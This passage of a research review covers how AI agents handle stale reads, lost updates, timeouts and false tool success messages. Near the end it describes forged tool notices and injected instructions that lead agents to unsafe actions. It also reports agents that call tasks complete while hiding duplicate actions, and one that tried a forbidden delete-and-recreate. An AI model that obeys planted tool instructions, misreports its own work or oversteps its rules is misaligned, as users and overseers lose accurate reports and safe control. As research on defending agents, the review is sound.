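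In another part of *ProbeID*, Chen and colleagues replaced four servers with altered versions that returned some wrong values. The agents received at least one wrong value in 15 of 16 tasks, yet the benchmark's task success rate stayed at 100%. When a checker first compared each tool's answers with a trusted record, wrong values still reached the agents in nine tasks, all from two tools. One was a matrix calculator. The test requests for it named matrices that nobody had created, so the original and altered versions returned the same error.

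## Actions by other users and outside events

An agent can read a record correctly through a working tool and still act on the wrong date if another user changes the date before the agent acts. Programmers call the outdated value a stale read. This can happen in ordinary use of a shared system, without a bug or an attacker.

### How one person's change gets lost

Suppose the airline's update tool replaces the whole list of flights, so every call has to include the flights that stay the same. The customer wants to move her return flight from 20 May to 22 May. While she is deciding, her husband uses the airline's website to move the outbound flight from 10 May to 11 May.

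| Step | Who acts | Action | Stored outbound and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Looks up the reservation | 10 May, 20 May |
| 2 | Agent | Lists the change and asks for confirmation | 10 May, 20 May |
| 3 | Husband | Moves the outbound flight | 11 May, 20 May |
| 4 | Customer | Says yes | 11 May, 20 May |
| 5 | Agent | Sends the full list with the new return date | 10 May, 22 May |

Step 5 erases the husband's change. This is called a lost update. Nobody receives an error message. The lookup was accurate when the agent made it, and a new lookup after step 5 would show what the agent expects. If the husband had acted before step 1 or after step 5, both changes could have survived.

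A tool that changes only the return date would avoid this loss, but updates to single dates can still conflict. If the customer wanted to return early, on 12 May, and her husband moved the outbound flight to 13 May, both updates would succeed and her return flight would be a day before her outbound one.

The risk grows with the time between reading and writing. If other people's edits arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length g is

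1 − e^(−λg)

If other people edit a record once a day on average, the chance that one of them edits it during a two-second gap is 0.002%. The chance rises to 0.35% for a five-minute gap and 39% for a request that waits twelve hours for approval. These odds don't apply to an attacker who can choose when to edit the record.

### Stale reads and stale caches

A cache can also leave the agent with the wrong date. Suppose the husband moves the return flight at 14:02. If the agent looks up the flight at 14:00, it gets the correct date, which goes out of date two minutes later. This stale read is a case of changed dynamics. If the agent looks up the flight at 14:05 and the cache still returns the old date, the result is already wrong when the agent reads it, so the stale cache is a case of corrupted perception.

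The tester can tell a stale read from a stale cache by comparing the reported value with what the database held at the moment of the lookup. The agent's log isn't enough, because it contains the old date in both cases. A second lookup corrects a stale read, but it doesn't help with a stale cache until the cache refreshes. Both can happen in one task, when an outside event changes the record and a cache then hides the change.

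### What agents get wrong

Overwriting someone's change is the most visible failure, but an agent can also act on an outdated premise without overwriting anything. In an example from *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent confirms that a hotel room is free, and then another guest books it. The agent's booking request will then probably fail. But if the husband has cancelled the return flight, the agent can still book a hotel for the night before that flight, because the hotel has no reason to reject the booking.

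Sometimes an agent misses available information because it looks in the wrong place. *ARE* (2025), which describes Meta's software for simulating such environments, gives the example of a user who wants a streaming password from his mother. The agent asks her in a chat app and looks for her reply there, but she replies by email. An agent that ignores the email notification will keep searching the chat.

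An agent can also mistake someone else's change for its own error. For example, it moves the return flight to 22 May, and the husband then moves it to 18 May. When the agent checks the reservation before writing its summary, it sees the correct current date, but it may conclude that its own update went wrong, apologize, and change the date back to 22 May.

### Shared control in τ²-bench

The customer in *τ²-Bench* has 30 tools for her phone, 15 of which change its settings. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's database. To measure how sharing control affects success, the researchers also ran a version in which the agent had all the tools and a written summary of the problem. When the customer kept her own tools, the success rate was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini.

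This drop is poor evidence about stale reads. Only one side acts at a time, and the customer mostly uses her tools when the agent asks her to, so surprise edits are rare. The agent must also explain each step to her and rely on what she says about her phone. If she misreports a setting, the agent's perception is wrong even though the phone works as expected. Human reviewers found errors by the simulated customer in 8 of 50 conversations, and three of these made the task impossible.

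### Gaia2's clock and events

Earlier benchmarks such as *τ-bench* pause the environment while the agent works, as *ARE* points out. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) counts the model's thinking time as time passing in the environment. The software pauses the simulation during each reply, then moves the clock forward by the time the reply took, which keeps server outages from affecting the result.

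Gaia2 has 800 human-written scenarios that test five abilities in equal numbers, on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. A further part, Noise, adds tool faults and irrelevant events. The scenario's author can schedule an event for a fixed time or have it follow another event. By default, the agent receives notifications of new emails and messages, calendar changes and cancelled orders, but not of new products in the shopping app. It can always open an app to check for changes.

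The Adaptability part tests whether an agent can revise a plan. A typical scenario goes like this:

1. The user asks the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend, and explains what to do if the friend prefers another property or time.
2. The agent makes the arrangements and reports back to the user.
3. The friend replies and suggests a different time.
4. The agent has to change the arrangements to match.

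This is a fair test of whether an agent responds to a change, but a weak test of whether it notices one. The event comes after the agent has reported back, so it never falls between a lookup and an update that depends on that lookup. The agent normally gets a notification, and the user has already told it what might happen. Distracting events make the task harder without making the real change less visible.

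Some Adaptability failures also happen before the agent has anything to adapt to. When the checking program runs between turns, it ends the scenario as soon as the agent makes a mistake. An agent that gets the original arrangements wrong therefore never sees the friend's reply, but the run still lowers its Adaptability score.

The Time part requires agents to act at the right moment in scenarios of up to five minutes. For example, the user asks the agent to message some colleagues about who will order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. An action can be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. Some of these scenarios include events that don't depend on the agent, such as a pair of shoes coming back into stock.

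### Adaptability and Time scores

The table shows the percentage of scenarios that models passed. The first three rows come from Froger and colleagues, and the last three come from Yang and colleagues in October 2026. Execution, which requires a long series of changes but no reaction to outside events, is included for comparison.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
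| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4 | 55.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 45.9 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.2 | 56.9 | 1.2 |

Adaptability scores have improved considerably, but Time scores remain close to zero, largely because models that reason at length miss the deadlines. Froger and colleagues repeated the Time scenarios with every action taking one simulated second, however long the model thought. GPT-5's score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's, without extended thinking, rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Some scenarios also require several actions at nearly the same moment, but the test's agent can make only one call at a time. A Time score of 2% is therefore weak evidence about whether a model notices other people's changes.

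*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) reports higher Adaptability scores on the English scenarios: 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 58.8% for GPT-5.4 and 51.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scenario counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and the models ran in different agent software, so these figures aren't comparable with the table's. The paper did not test Time scenarios.

Repeated runs matter here too, because a difference between single runs may reflect only the agent's inconsistency. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 25 Adaptability and 25 Time scenarios, seven times each on three versions of the simulation software. All three versions delivered every scheduled event on time. Two runs of a scenario gave different results about as often on the same version as on different versions.

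### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers call the gap between a lookup and the action that relies on it a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) defines the flaw to cover changes made by an attacker or by any other outside process, so the definition includes the husband's edit.

Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, each with at least two tool calls. They marked a task as vulnerable if one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged. Fifty-six tasks met this definition. The researchers labelled sequences of calls and did not change the data during a run, so the result measures how often ordinary office tasks are vulnerable to such changes, not how often agents fail.

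They then tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two tools into one reduced the average gap between their calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in a simulated workplace chat.

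With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It probably counts only the sequences that the monitor flagged, because 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

Combining tools is the most promising of these ideas, but it works only if the model has nothing to decide between the two calls. The airline agent has to show the customer the new flight and wait for her answer. A combined tool would remove the model's thinking time but not the customer's, which is usually much longer.

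The subject has attracted little research. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on it. One is by Lilienthal and Hong. The other found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, which arises because a web page can change after the agent plans its next click.

DynaWeave, a program by Yang and colleagues, can change the environment between an agent's check and its next action. It has a language model invent plausible outside events for an existing task, and it can trigger one immediately after a particular tool call. For example, a room can become unavailable just after the agent has checked it. The event may be loud (the agent receives a notice), silent (the agent must use its tools to discover the change) or partial (the agent learns only some of what changed).

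The scoring must change with the environment. If the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the checking program must check for the new time. If the room becomes unavailable, the agent must find another room, because it still doesn't have permission to reschedule the meeting. DynaWeave's strictest validation also confirms that the original solution now fails and an adapted one passes. With the events switched off, the checks must agree with those of the original task, which makes paired runs possible.

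Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen3.5 models on 2,095 such scenarios but did not compare how agents handle loud and silent events. The largest model's Adaptability score rose only from 0.0% to 2.1%. On ToolMaze, the three models' average success rates after a false tool result rose from 5–9% to 8–13%. Training on real changes thus helped somewhat with false reports, but the models still failed most of the time. The researchers suggest that the training scenarios may have lacked this kind of fault.

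None of these tests has two independent agents editing the same record at the same time. One part of Gaia2 uses several agents, but there a main agent instructs helpers that each run one app. The helpers work only when called, so they don't compete with the main agent as the husband does.

### Version numbers, conditional writes and locks

Databases have long had ways to handle simultaneous edits, and an agent can use them if its tools make them available. The simplest is a version number that increases whenever anyone changes the record. The number can also help the agent distinguish a real change from a false report.

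| Second lookup | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 18 May, version 8 | Someone edited the reservation |
| 18 May, version 7 | One of the two lookups was wrong, since an edit would have raised the number |
| 20 May, version 8 | Someone changed another field, or changed the date and then changed it back |
| 20 May, version 7 | Nothing changed, or a cache returned an old copy of both |

The second row would be strong evidence of corrupted perception if every edit raises the number and the fault does not change it.

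Rereading the version just before an update shortens the gap in which the record could change, but doesn't close it. A conditional write closes the gap because the agent tells the database to apply the update only if the record is still at version 7, and the database checks the number and makes the change as a single operation. In the lost-update example, the husband's edit would have raised the version to 8, so the database would have rejected step 5. It would also reject an update with a version number that an attacker had made up, provided the update went straight to the real database.

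A rejection indicates that the record has changed, but not how the agent should respond. The agent should read the reservation again and combine the two changes, with the outbound flight on 11 May and the return on 22 May. An agent that treats the rejection as a temporary fault may just fetch the new version number and resend its old list, which erases the husband's change. If he had moved the return flight too, the agent would need to ask the customer which date she wanted.

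Conditional writes also protect only the record they check. When the agent books a hotel, checking the version of the hotel booking does not detect whether the flight has been rescheduled. Conditional writes do not detect false values either. If the lookup shows the wrong date with the correct version number, the database will accept an update based on that date.

A lock prevents the conflict by stopping everyone else from editing the record until the agent has finished. This suits a gap of a few seconds, but if the agent locks the reservation while the customer thinks, her husband can't change anything. An agent that crashes may also leave the record locked. Locks therefore usually expire, after which the agent has to check again. A lock can't stop a friend from changing her mind or correct an earlier false reading. Lilienthal and Hong note that locks and single-step operations are classic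 defences in operating systems, but agents have no such built-in protection between tool calls.

Version numbers can also keep an agent from blaming itself for someone else's change. If its update produced version 9 and the next lookup shows version 10, someone else has changed the record since. This works only if the agent knows which version its update produced, and it may not know if the update timed out. A log that names the author of each edit is better because it also shows who to ask.

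## Actions whose outcome is misreported

An agent that changes a record usually learns the outcome from the tool's reply, which may be missing or wrong. A timeout may follow an action that never ran or one that succeeded, and a success message may follow an action that had no effect. An agent that guesses wrong may charge a customer twice or confirm a flight that was never booked.

### One timeout, several possible states

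If the airline agent asks a payment tool to charge the customer $60 for changing her flight and the call times out, the agent sees the same message whether or not the charge went through.

| What happened | State of the account | What went wrong | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never ran | No charge | The call had no effect (T) | Send it again |
| The request half ran | Card charged, but reservation still marked unpaid | The call had only part of its effect (T) | Complete the missing part |
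| The request ran, but the reply got lost | One charge | Only the reply (Z) | Leave it alone |
| The request is still waiting in a queue | No charge yet, but one is coming | The timing of the effect (T) | Wait, or resend in a way that can't charge twice |

The third row is a lost acknowledgement, an action that took effect although the agent received an error or no reply. It is a case of corrupted perception, because the payment system did what the agent asked. The first row is a case of changed dynamics, because the environment did not respond as the agent expected. A timeout is therefore a common case in which the two disturbances produce identical text. Tests built on the assumption that failed calls never take effect, such as the benchmark Bench2Robust, cover only the first row.

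Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment. When an action timed out, the error reply was byte-for-byte identical whether or not the action had taken effect, and the agents could not tell the two cases apart. An agent's first response was the same in 87% of pairs of runs that differed only in whether the action had taken effect, compared with 82% of pairs of runs of the same case.

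Strong models handled lost acknowledgements well because they looked up the record before trying again. The six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of these runs, while two weaker models did so in 18%. Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Removing that sentence raised the rate of duplicate actions from 12% to 22% across six models on faults that a lookup could resolve.

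An agent may also fail to repeat an action that did not take effect. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 12 tasks, using an ambiguous reply about whether an operation had taken effect. The models completed 70 of 180 runs without the ambiguous reply, 67 of 180 with it when the operation had taken effect, and only 14 of 180 with it when the operation had not. In 235 of the 310 runs in which the fault occurred, the agent neither successfully checked the relevant record nor successfully retried.

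An agent that carries on without retrying will perform almost normally when an action ran but its acknowledgement was lost, and will fail when the action never ran. The reverse is true of an agent that always retries. A tester who uses only one of these cases may therefore reward a habit that does damage in the other.

The success rate also doesn't always reflect bad decisions. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added an ambiguous server error to tasks in a set of nine simulated apps. The error lowered the average pass rate of 16 models from 69.5% to 56.6%. The drop varied widely, even among strong models. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 96.6% to 96.2%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 92.4% to 76.7%. Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, fell from 59.3% to 39.9%. On average, the models mishandled the error in up to half of the runs, for example by retrying without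 checking. But in 51% of the mishandled runs, the app's own safeguards prevented damage by refusing the repeated action, while 41% ended with a duplicate.

### UndoBench's paired runs

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested how recovery depends on when a fault strikes. The main results cover 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, wiring money and deploying software. Each trial is a paired run with a single fault. The recovery rate counts only pairs in which the clean run succeeded:

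recovery rate = pairs where both runs succeeded ÷ pairs where the clean run succeeded

The recovery rate covers only pairs in which the clean run succeeded, so an agent that can't do a task at all doesn't count as bad at recovery. In the main study, which used two small Llama models and tested only lost acknowledgements, 2,406 of 2,880 clean runs succeeded. The agents recovered in 1,124 of those pairs, or 46.7%. Dividing by all 2,880 pairs would have given 39.0%. The measure still includes some chance failures.

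Sah and colleagues check both the final state and a log of every effect on the outside systems. The log is necessary because a repeated action may not show in the final state. For example, a record looks the same whether an agent sets a return date to 22 May once or twice. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) also uses the target system's own records to count repeated effects. When responses were lost or delayed, effects were repeated in 66 of 100 trials with each of three simpler recovery methods, and in none with the paper's fullest method.

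The comparison of fault timing used two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. With naive retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times after any error, the recovery rate was 78.44% when the fault occurred before the call made its change and 21.48% when it occurred after the change but before the reply. The rates were almost the same, at 79.0% and 21.7%, among the 743 cases that counted in both conditions. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used only 12 workflows, and its 95% confidence interval is 27 to 85 percentage points.

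The difference comes from duplicates. When the fault occurred before the change, naive retry caused no duplicates in the pairs that counted. When the acknowledgement was lost, it caused duplicates in 65.6% of all Gemini trials and 51.3% of all GLM trials.

### Whether the agents saw the same error

Sah and colleagues do not quote the error message the agents received in either condition. They give connection timeouts and address-lookup errors as examples of faults before the change, and a dropped connection as their example of a lost acknowledgement. Their log labels each fault with the phase in which it occurred, but they don't say whether the agents could see that label.

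The wording should matter little for naive retry, which repeats the call after any error. The gap between 78% and 21% shows that the same response is harmless in one state and harmful in the other, but not whether a model could have distinguished the two states.

The wording matters more for verify-before-retry, which looks up the outcome first and repeats the call only if that seems safe. It could not look up the outcome on seven of the 12 workflows. In one set of lost-acknowledgement runs, it did not repeat the call on any of the seven, which was correct each time. If it had done the same when the fault occurred before the change, the work would have stayed undone and the overall recovery rate could not have exceeded 42% (320 of 759 pairs), but the reported rate was 77%.

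Something must therefore have led to different behaviour in the two conditions. The error message may have revealed the phase, or the models may have resent the calls themselves. The two sets of runs also appear to have used different models, so the comparison can't establish the cause. UndoBench is good evidence about how retry methods perform in different states, but Li's identical replies are a better test of agents that can't tell which state they are in.

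### What verification and deduplication add

Sah and colleagues compared four methods on the four workflows where a fault could realistically occur at any of the three points. They added verify-before-retry after the main study, so its results are exploratory. EvoUndo-RB1 logs its own calls but could not look up their outcomes in this test, so it fell back on retrying.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
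|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Retry with a deduplication key | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Retry with a local log (EvoUndo-RB1) | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Verify before retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

Naive retry does better on these four workflows than on all 12, partly because three of them tolerate a repeated call. Git, for example, does not create the same release tag twice. Verification still raised recovery from 43.13% to 75.00% after a lost acknowledgement. Verification made no difference when the fault occurred before the change, since a retry had nothing to duplicate.

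Half-finished actions were much harder, because the agent needs to know the state and also have an action that can repair it. All the successes with verification came from one workflow, a software deployment where the lookup found the new service already in place and the agent could continue from there. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked the repair. In the storage workflow, the lookup couldn't detect a partly uploaded file, so the method uploaded it again.

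A deduplication key, usually called an idempotency key, is a label that the agent's software attaches to a request. The server stores the label, carries out the request at most once, and returns the original result for any repeat. If the charge for the flight change has the label "change-fee-417", the agent can send it five times and the customer will pay once.

Keys work only if the server supports them, and just three of the 12 workflows used tools that did. Attaching keys to every call therefore raised recovery after a lost acknowledgement only from 21.48% to 33.20%. When Sah and colleagues added server-side deduplication to every endpoint, recovery rose to 97.24% (741 of 762 pairs) and the duplicates disappeared. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, an invalid request or response stopped the run before the model called any tool. In the other four, the model wrote a malformed call later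 in the task.

This improvement came from the tools, which made it safe to resend a request whether or not the first one had run. The models no longer needed to work out what had happened, and they were no better at doing so.

### When checking first is not enough

Verification works only if an action that has taken effect shows up in the lookup, and in real systems it often does not. The lookup may go to a copy of the database that has not yet received the change, so an agent that checks immediately finds nothing and retries needlessly (*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, 2026).

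A request still waiting in a queue causes the same problem. The six strongest models in Li's tests almost never repeated an action after a lost acknowledgement, but they repeated it in 56% of runs when the original request was still queued. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%, and Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the action in 68% of runs.

Li also proved that no policy relying on verification alone can avoid this, unless it knows how long a request can remain in transit. The argument is short:

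1. Suppose a policy acts only on what it observes, and always completes the task within ten minutes if the original request never ran.
2. In that case, completing the task means sending the charge again, so the policy must do so within ten minutes.
3. Now suppose the original request is waiting in a queue and will run after an hour.
4. For the first hour, every reply and lookup is the same as if the request had never run, so the policy sends the charge again at the same point.
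5. The original request then runs as well, and the customer pays twice.

The earlier indistinguishability argument also applies here, to an action instead of a reading. If the agent knows the maximum delay, it can avoid the problem by waiting that long before checking. When every delayed request ran after 90 seconds and the agent waited two minutes before checking, the action took effect exactly once in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs.

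Agents can duplicate more actions with an unreliable lookup than with none. When agents had no way to look up an action, they duplicated it in 13% of runs, compared with 28% when they had an up-to-date lookup and 31% when the lookup lagged. Agents without a lookup usually asked a human operator, whereas agents with a lookup trusted it. The simulated operator always knew the truth, so asking a real operator would be less effective.

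Telling a model that checks will be automatic can have a similar effect. Li added a safety program that told the model it would verify before any identical retry. When requests were delayed, this reduced the share of runs in which GPT-6 Sol asked the operator from 12% to 3%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The program's lookup couldn't detect a waiting request either.

A check may also succeed only because it runs before a fault returns. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the problem was solved after a test write had succeeded in the short gap before the fault came back.

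*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) describes how a delayed request can undo later work if it runs after newer requests. Suppose the agent asks to move the return flight to 22 May, gets a timeout and successfully resends the request. The customer then changes her mind, and the agent moves the flight to 24 May. If the first request then runs, the reservation goes back to 22 May. To the agent, this looks just like another user's edit, but asking the husband whether he changed the flight would not explain it, because the agent made the request itself.

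### How agents use deduplication keys

Deduplication keys handle most of these cases, because the delayed original and the retry carry the same key. When Li let every action accept a key, duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61% to 9% of runs for the four models tested, and duplicates from requests that the network delivered twice fell from 74% to 7%. The agent receives no error when a request is delivered twice, so only a key attached to the first attempt can help.

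The agent reused the original key in 432 retries of delayed requests, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent the first attempt without a key or invented a new key for the retry.

Whether a model retries with the right key can depend on small differences in the prompt's wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for a timed-out request, together with an invalid one. Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two larger models in the same family chose correctly every time.

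They also distinguish justified retries from lucky ones. A lookup that returns "not found" may mean that the action never ran, is still running, or ran but isn't visible yet. Retrying without a valid key gives the correct result in the first case and a duplicate in the other two. With the "Candidate recovery key" wording, Luna made 11 such retries, all of which would have been scored as successful recoveries in a test where the action had never run.

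Users can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% of them it also listed no action as uncertain.

### False success messages

A tool can also return a success message for a change that never took place, the opposite of a lost acknowledgement. The airline's update tool might reply "success" while the return flight stays on 20 May. If the agent tells the customer that she now flies on 22 May, she may miss her flight. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) catalogues tool-use anomalies, including a related one in which an agent finishes its workflow assuming that an unconfirmed action succeeded when it had no effect.

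A false success message involves both kinds of disturbance. The call didn't have its usual effect, so T has changed, and the reply says it did, so the agent's perception is wrong too. Unlike a timeout, a false success message gives the agent no particular reason to check.

He et al. test this in SSCBench with a fault that suppresses a flight update but leaves the tool's success message in place. Three other faults falsify a value the agent reads, showing an earlier return date, the wrong payment type or the wrong option for an ordered item. Each of the four faults has 30 cases, and a model faces a case only after solving the same task without the fault. Repeated trials with five models produced 1,191 faulted runs. The results below come from each model's first trial of each case.

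### When counterevidence arrives

An agent can ignore evidence only if it has already seen that evidence. He and colleagues therefore set five conditions for valid counterevidence:

- Its source is at least as authoritative as the false reply.
- It concerns the same item, such as the same reservation.
- It concerns the same state or request. A lookup after a later edit wouldn't show whether the earlier update had worked.
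- It rests on information that the fault did not alter.
- Together with what the agent already knows about the task and tools, it is enough to contradict the false claim.

They then record two times in each run. The evidence time is the step at which the last piece of the required counterevidence reaches the agent. If that never happens, the evidence time is infinite. The first-use time is the first step after the fault at which a message, tool call or handoff depends on the affected fact. Incorrect uses of the fact count, but looking it up doesn't.

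Suppose a test suppresses a flight change but tells the agent that the change succeeded. One agent tells the customer that her flight has moved and then reads the unchanged reservation. Another reads the reservation first and still tells her that the flight has moved. Both relied on the false message, but only the second did so despite evidence against it.

He and colleagues could classify 141 runs with a suppressed update. The models differed enormously in when they saw the unchanged reservation.

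| Model | Runs | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |

The agents relied on the false success in 101 of the 141 runs, or 72%. They had seen the counterevidence before relying on it in only 17 of those runs. They saw the counterevidence afterwards in 27 and never saw it in 57.

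The table implies that 17 of the 57 runs with counterevidence before first use (30%) relied on the false message, as did all 84 runs without timely counterevidence. The overall rate of 72% therefore mostly reflects how often agents failed to check, and much less how they treated evidence once they had it. DeepSeek Flash alone accounted for at least 13 of the 17 cases of reliance despite evidence.

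The 30% and 100% figures don't isolate the effect of seeing the evidence, because the agents chose whether to look. A cautious model may both check more often and believe messages less readily. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, always read the reservation first and relied on the false message only once.

### Removing the cue to check

A paired experiment with four of the models gives better evidence about the effect of checking. In it, He and colleagues ran 115 cases with and without a cue to read the reservation back.

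| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reservation back at some point | 61 of 115 | 18 of 115 |
| Saw counterevidence before first use | 54 of 115 | 0 of 115 |
| Relied on the false success | 76 of 115 | 115 of 115 |

Reliance was 66% with the cue and 100% without it, although the fault and the models were the same. Without the cue, none of the models had any contrary evidence when they first used the result, so the increase does not show that they had become more stubborn. Removing the cue may also have changed other behaviour, so He and colleagues do not attribute the whole increase to the timing of the evidence.

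In another paired check, they altered the authoritative record the agent could read so that it agreed with the false success message. The agent then relied on the message in all 56 runs, compared with 47 when the record contradicted it. In the other nine runs, the contradiction had apparently kept the agent from relying on the message.

### Why the same failure rate can mean different things

When the faulty lookup gave a false return date, it showed the return flight before the outbound flight, so the same reply contained evidence against the false date. All 149 runs had this evidence before they first used the date, and all 149 relied on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro also relied on the false claim in every run with suppressed updates, but in those runs it received no counterevidence.

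Both failure rates are 100%, but only the first shows that agents overlooked a contradiction they could have noticed by comparing the dates within a reply. To find a discrepancy, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have had to look up the reservation again after updating it, and its results don't show whether it would have believed what it found.

In 26 of the 27 runs where agents saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the message, they no longer endorsed the false claim by the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where they had seen the reservation beforehand, they still endorsed the claim. Withdrawing the claim doesn't undo actions the agent took because of it. If the agent has already booked a hotel for the new dates, it also has to cancel the booking.

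Sometimes the agent notices the problem only when it can no longer fix it. In a small test in *EnvOS* (2026), the environment altered a value after the agent had entered it. The agent noticed in all ten runs. It corrected the value in the seven runs where the form was still open, but not in the three where it had already submitted the form. In those three, it tried to delete and recreate the entry, which the rules prohibited, although it could have reported the problem.

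These cases are hard to separate automatically when the agent sees nothing that contradicts the false claim. He and colleagues compared human labels with those of AgentRx, a program that diagnoses failures from an agent's log. Among runs in which the agent relied on the false claim, across all four faults, an adapted version of AgentRx identified 93% when counterevidence appeared before the agent first used the claim, 90% when it appeared later, and only 9% when it never appeared. To find the failures in that last group, the tester has to compare the agent's claims with the database.

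## When agents take one for the other

Suppose the airline agent calls the update tool and gets this reply: "We have retired this tool. Send flight changes to the booking service at the address below." The agent sees the same text whether the airline wrote the notice or an attacker planted it. If the airline wrote it, the agent should use the new service, but if an attacker planted it, doing so would send the customer's details to a stranger.

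An agent can confuse corrupted perception with real change in two ways. In a false acceptance, it treats corrupted perception as a real change, for example by accepting a forged address, policy or bank account. In a false rejection, it treats a real change as an attack or an error. It may ignore a genuine notice, keep following an outdated manual, or reject today's date because it is later than anything in its training data.

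### What each error costs

False acceptance can cause irreversible damage, such as a payment to the wrong account. False rejection more often leaves a task unfinished, which the user can see and fix, but it can also do harm, as when the agent undoes the husband's edit.

These costs determine how sure the agent should be before it acts on a notice. Let p be the probability that the notice is genuine, A the cost of accepting a forged notice and R the cost of rejecting a genuine one. Accepting is better on average when

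p × R > (1 − p) × A, or p > A ÷ (A + R)

If a notice only renames a field, accepting a forgery may do about as much harm as rejecting a genuine notice, so the agent should accept the notice if it is more than 50% sure that it is genuine. If the notice gives a new account for payments, accepting a forgery might do 20 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine notice, so the agent should be more than 95% sure.

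An agent that becomes more suspicious of everything will accept fewer forged notices but reject more genuine ones, because it has no better evidence for telling them apart. To reduce both errors, it needs independent evidence.

### Forged notices of change

Some attacks in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) are disguised as error messages. In one, a tool for looking up research articles returns an error with instructions the agent supposedly has to follow to get the result.

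Genuine error messages often contain instructions too. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) counted 3,001 error messages in 150 widely used servers, and 949 of them (32%) included a next step. Tool authors wrote these steps for developers, so even a genuine one may not suit an agent.

False notices can come from neglected tools as well as from attackers. Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025), in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, imitated outdated hints from such tools by adding a "system policy note" to a tool's reply, stating a rule that conflicted with what the user wanted. Across 11 models, the agents called the function named in the note in 17% to 41% of cases, averaging 27.8%. The note appeared only if the agent called a particular tool at the right moment, so the rate among agents that read it may be higher.

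The problem was often not visible in the final result. In tasks that ended correctly both with and without the note, agents still called the function named in the note 14.5% of the time on average.

Plausible forgeries can make agents act unsafely more often than direct orders do. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to help run a computer network. When a ticket or log contained a direct order, such as to ignore policy, the models chose an unsafe action in 67.5% of cases. When it contained a forged approval, emergency, vendor notice or update to the written procedures, they did so in 97.5%. These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger ones.

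### AgentDyn and the cost of ignoring instructions

Older injection benchmarks barely penalize an agent for ignoring every instruction in its tool results. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most advanced earlier benchmark they examined, required the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool result.

They wrote 60 tasks in which the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from a tool, website or email. For example, a bank may ask for a verification code it has just emailed, or a code repository may return a conflict error with an instruction to fetch the latest version first. They combined these tasks with planted attacks to make 560 attack cases. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

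| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
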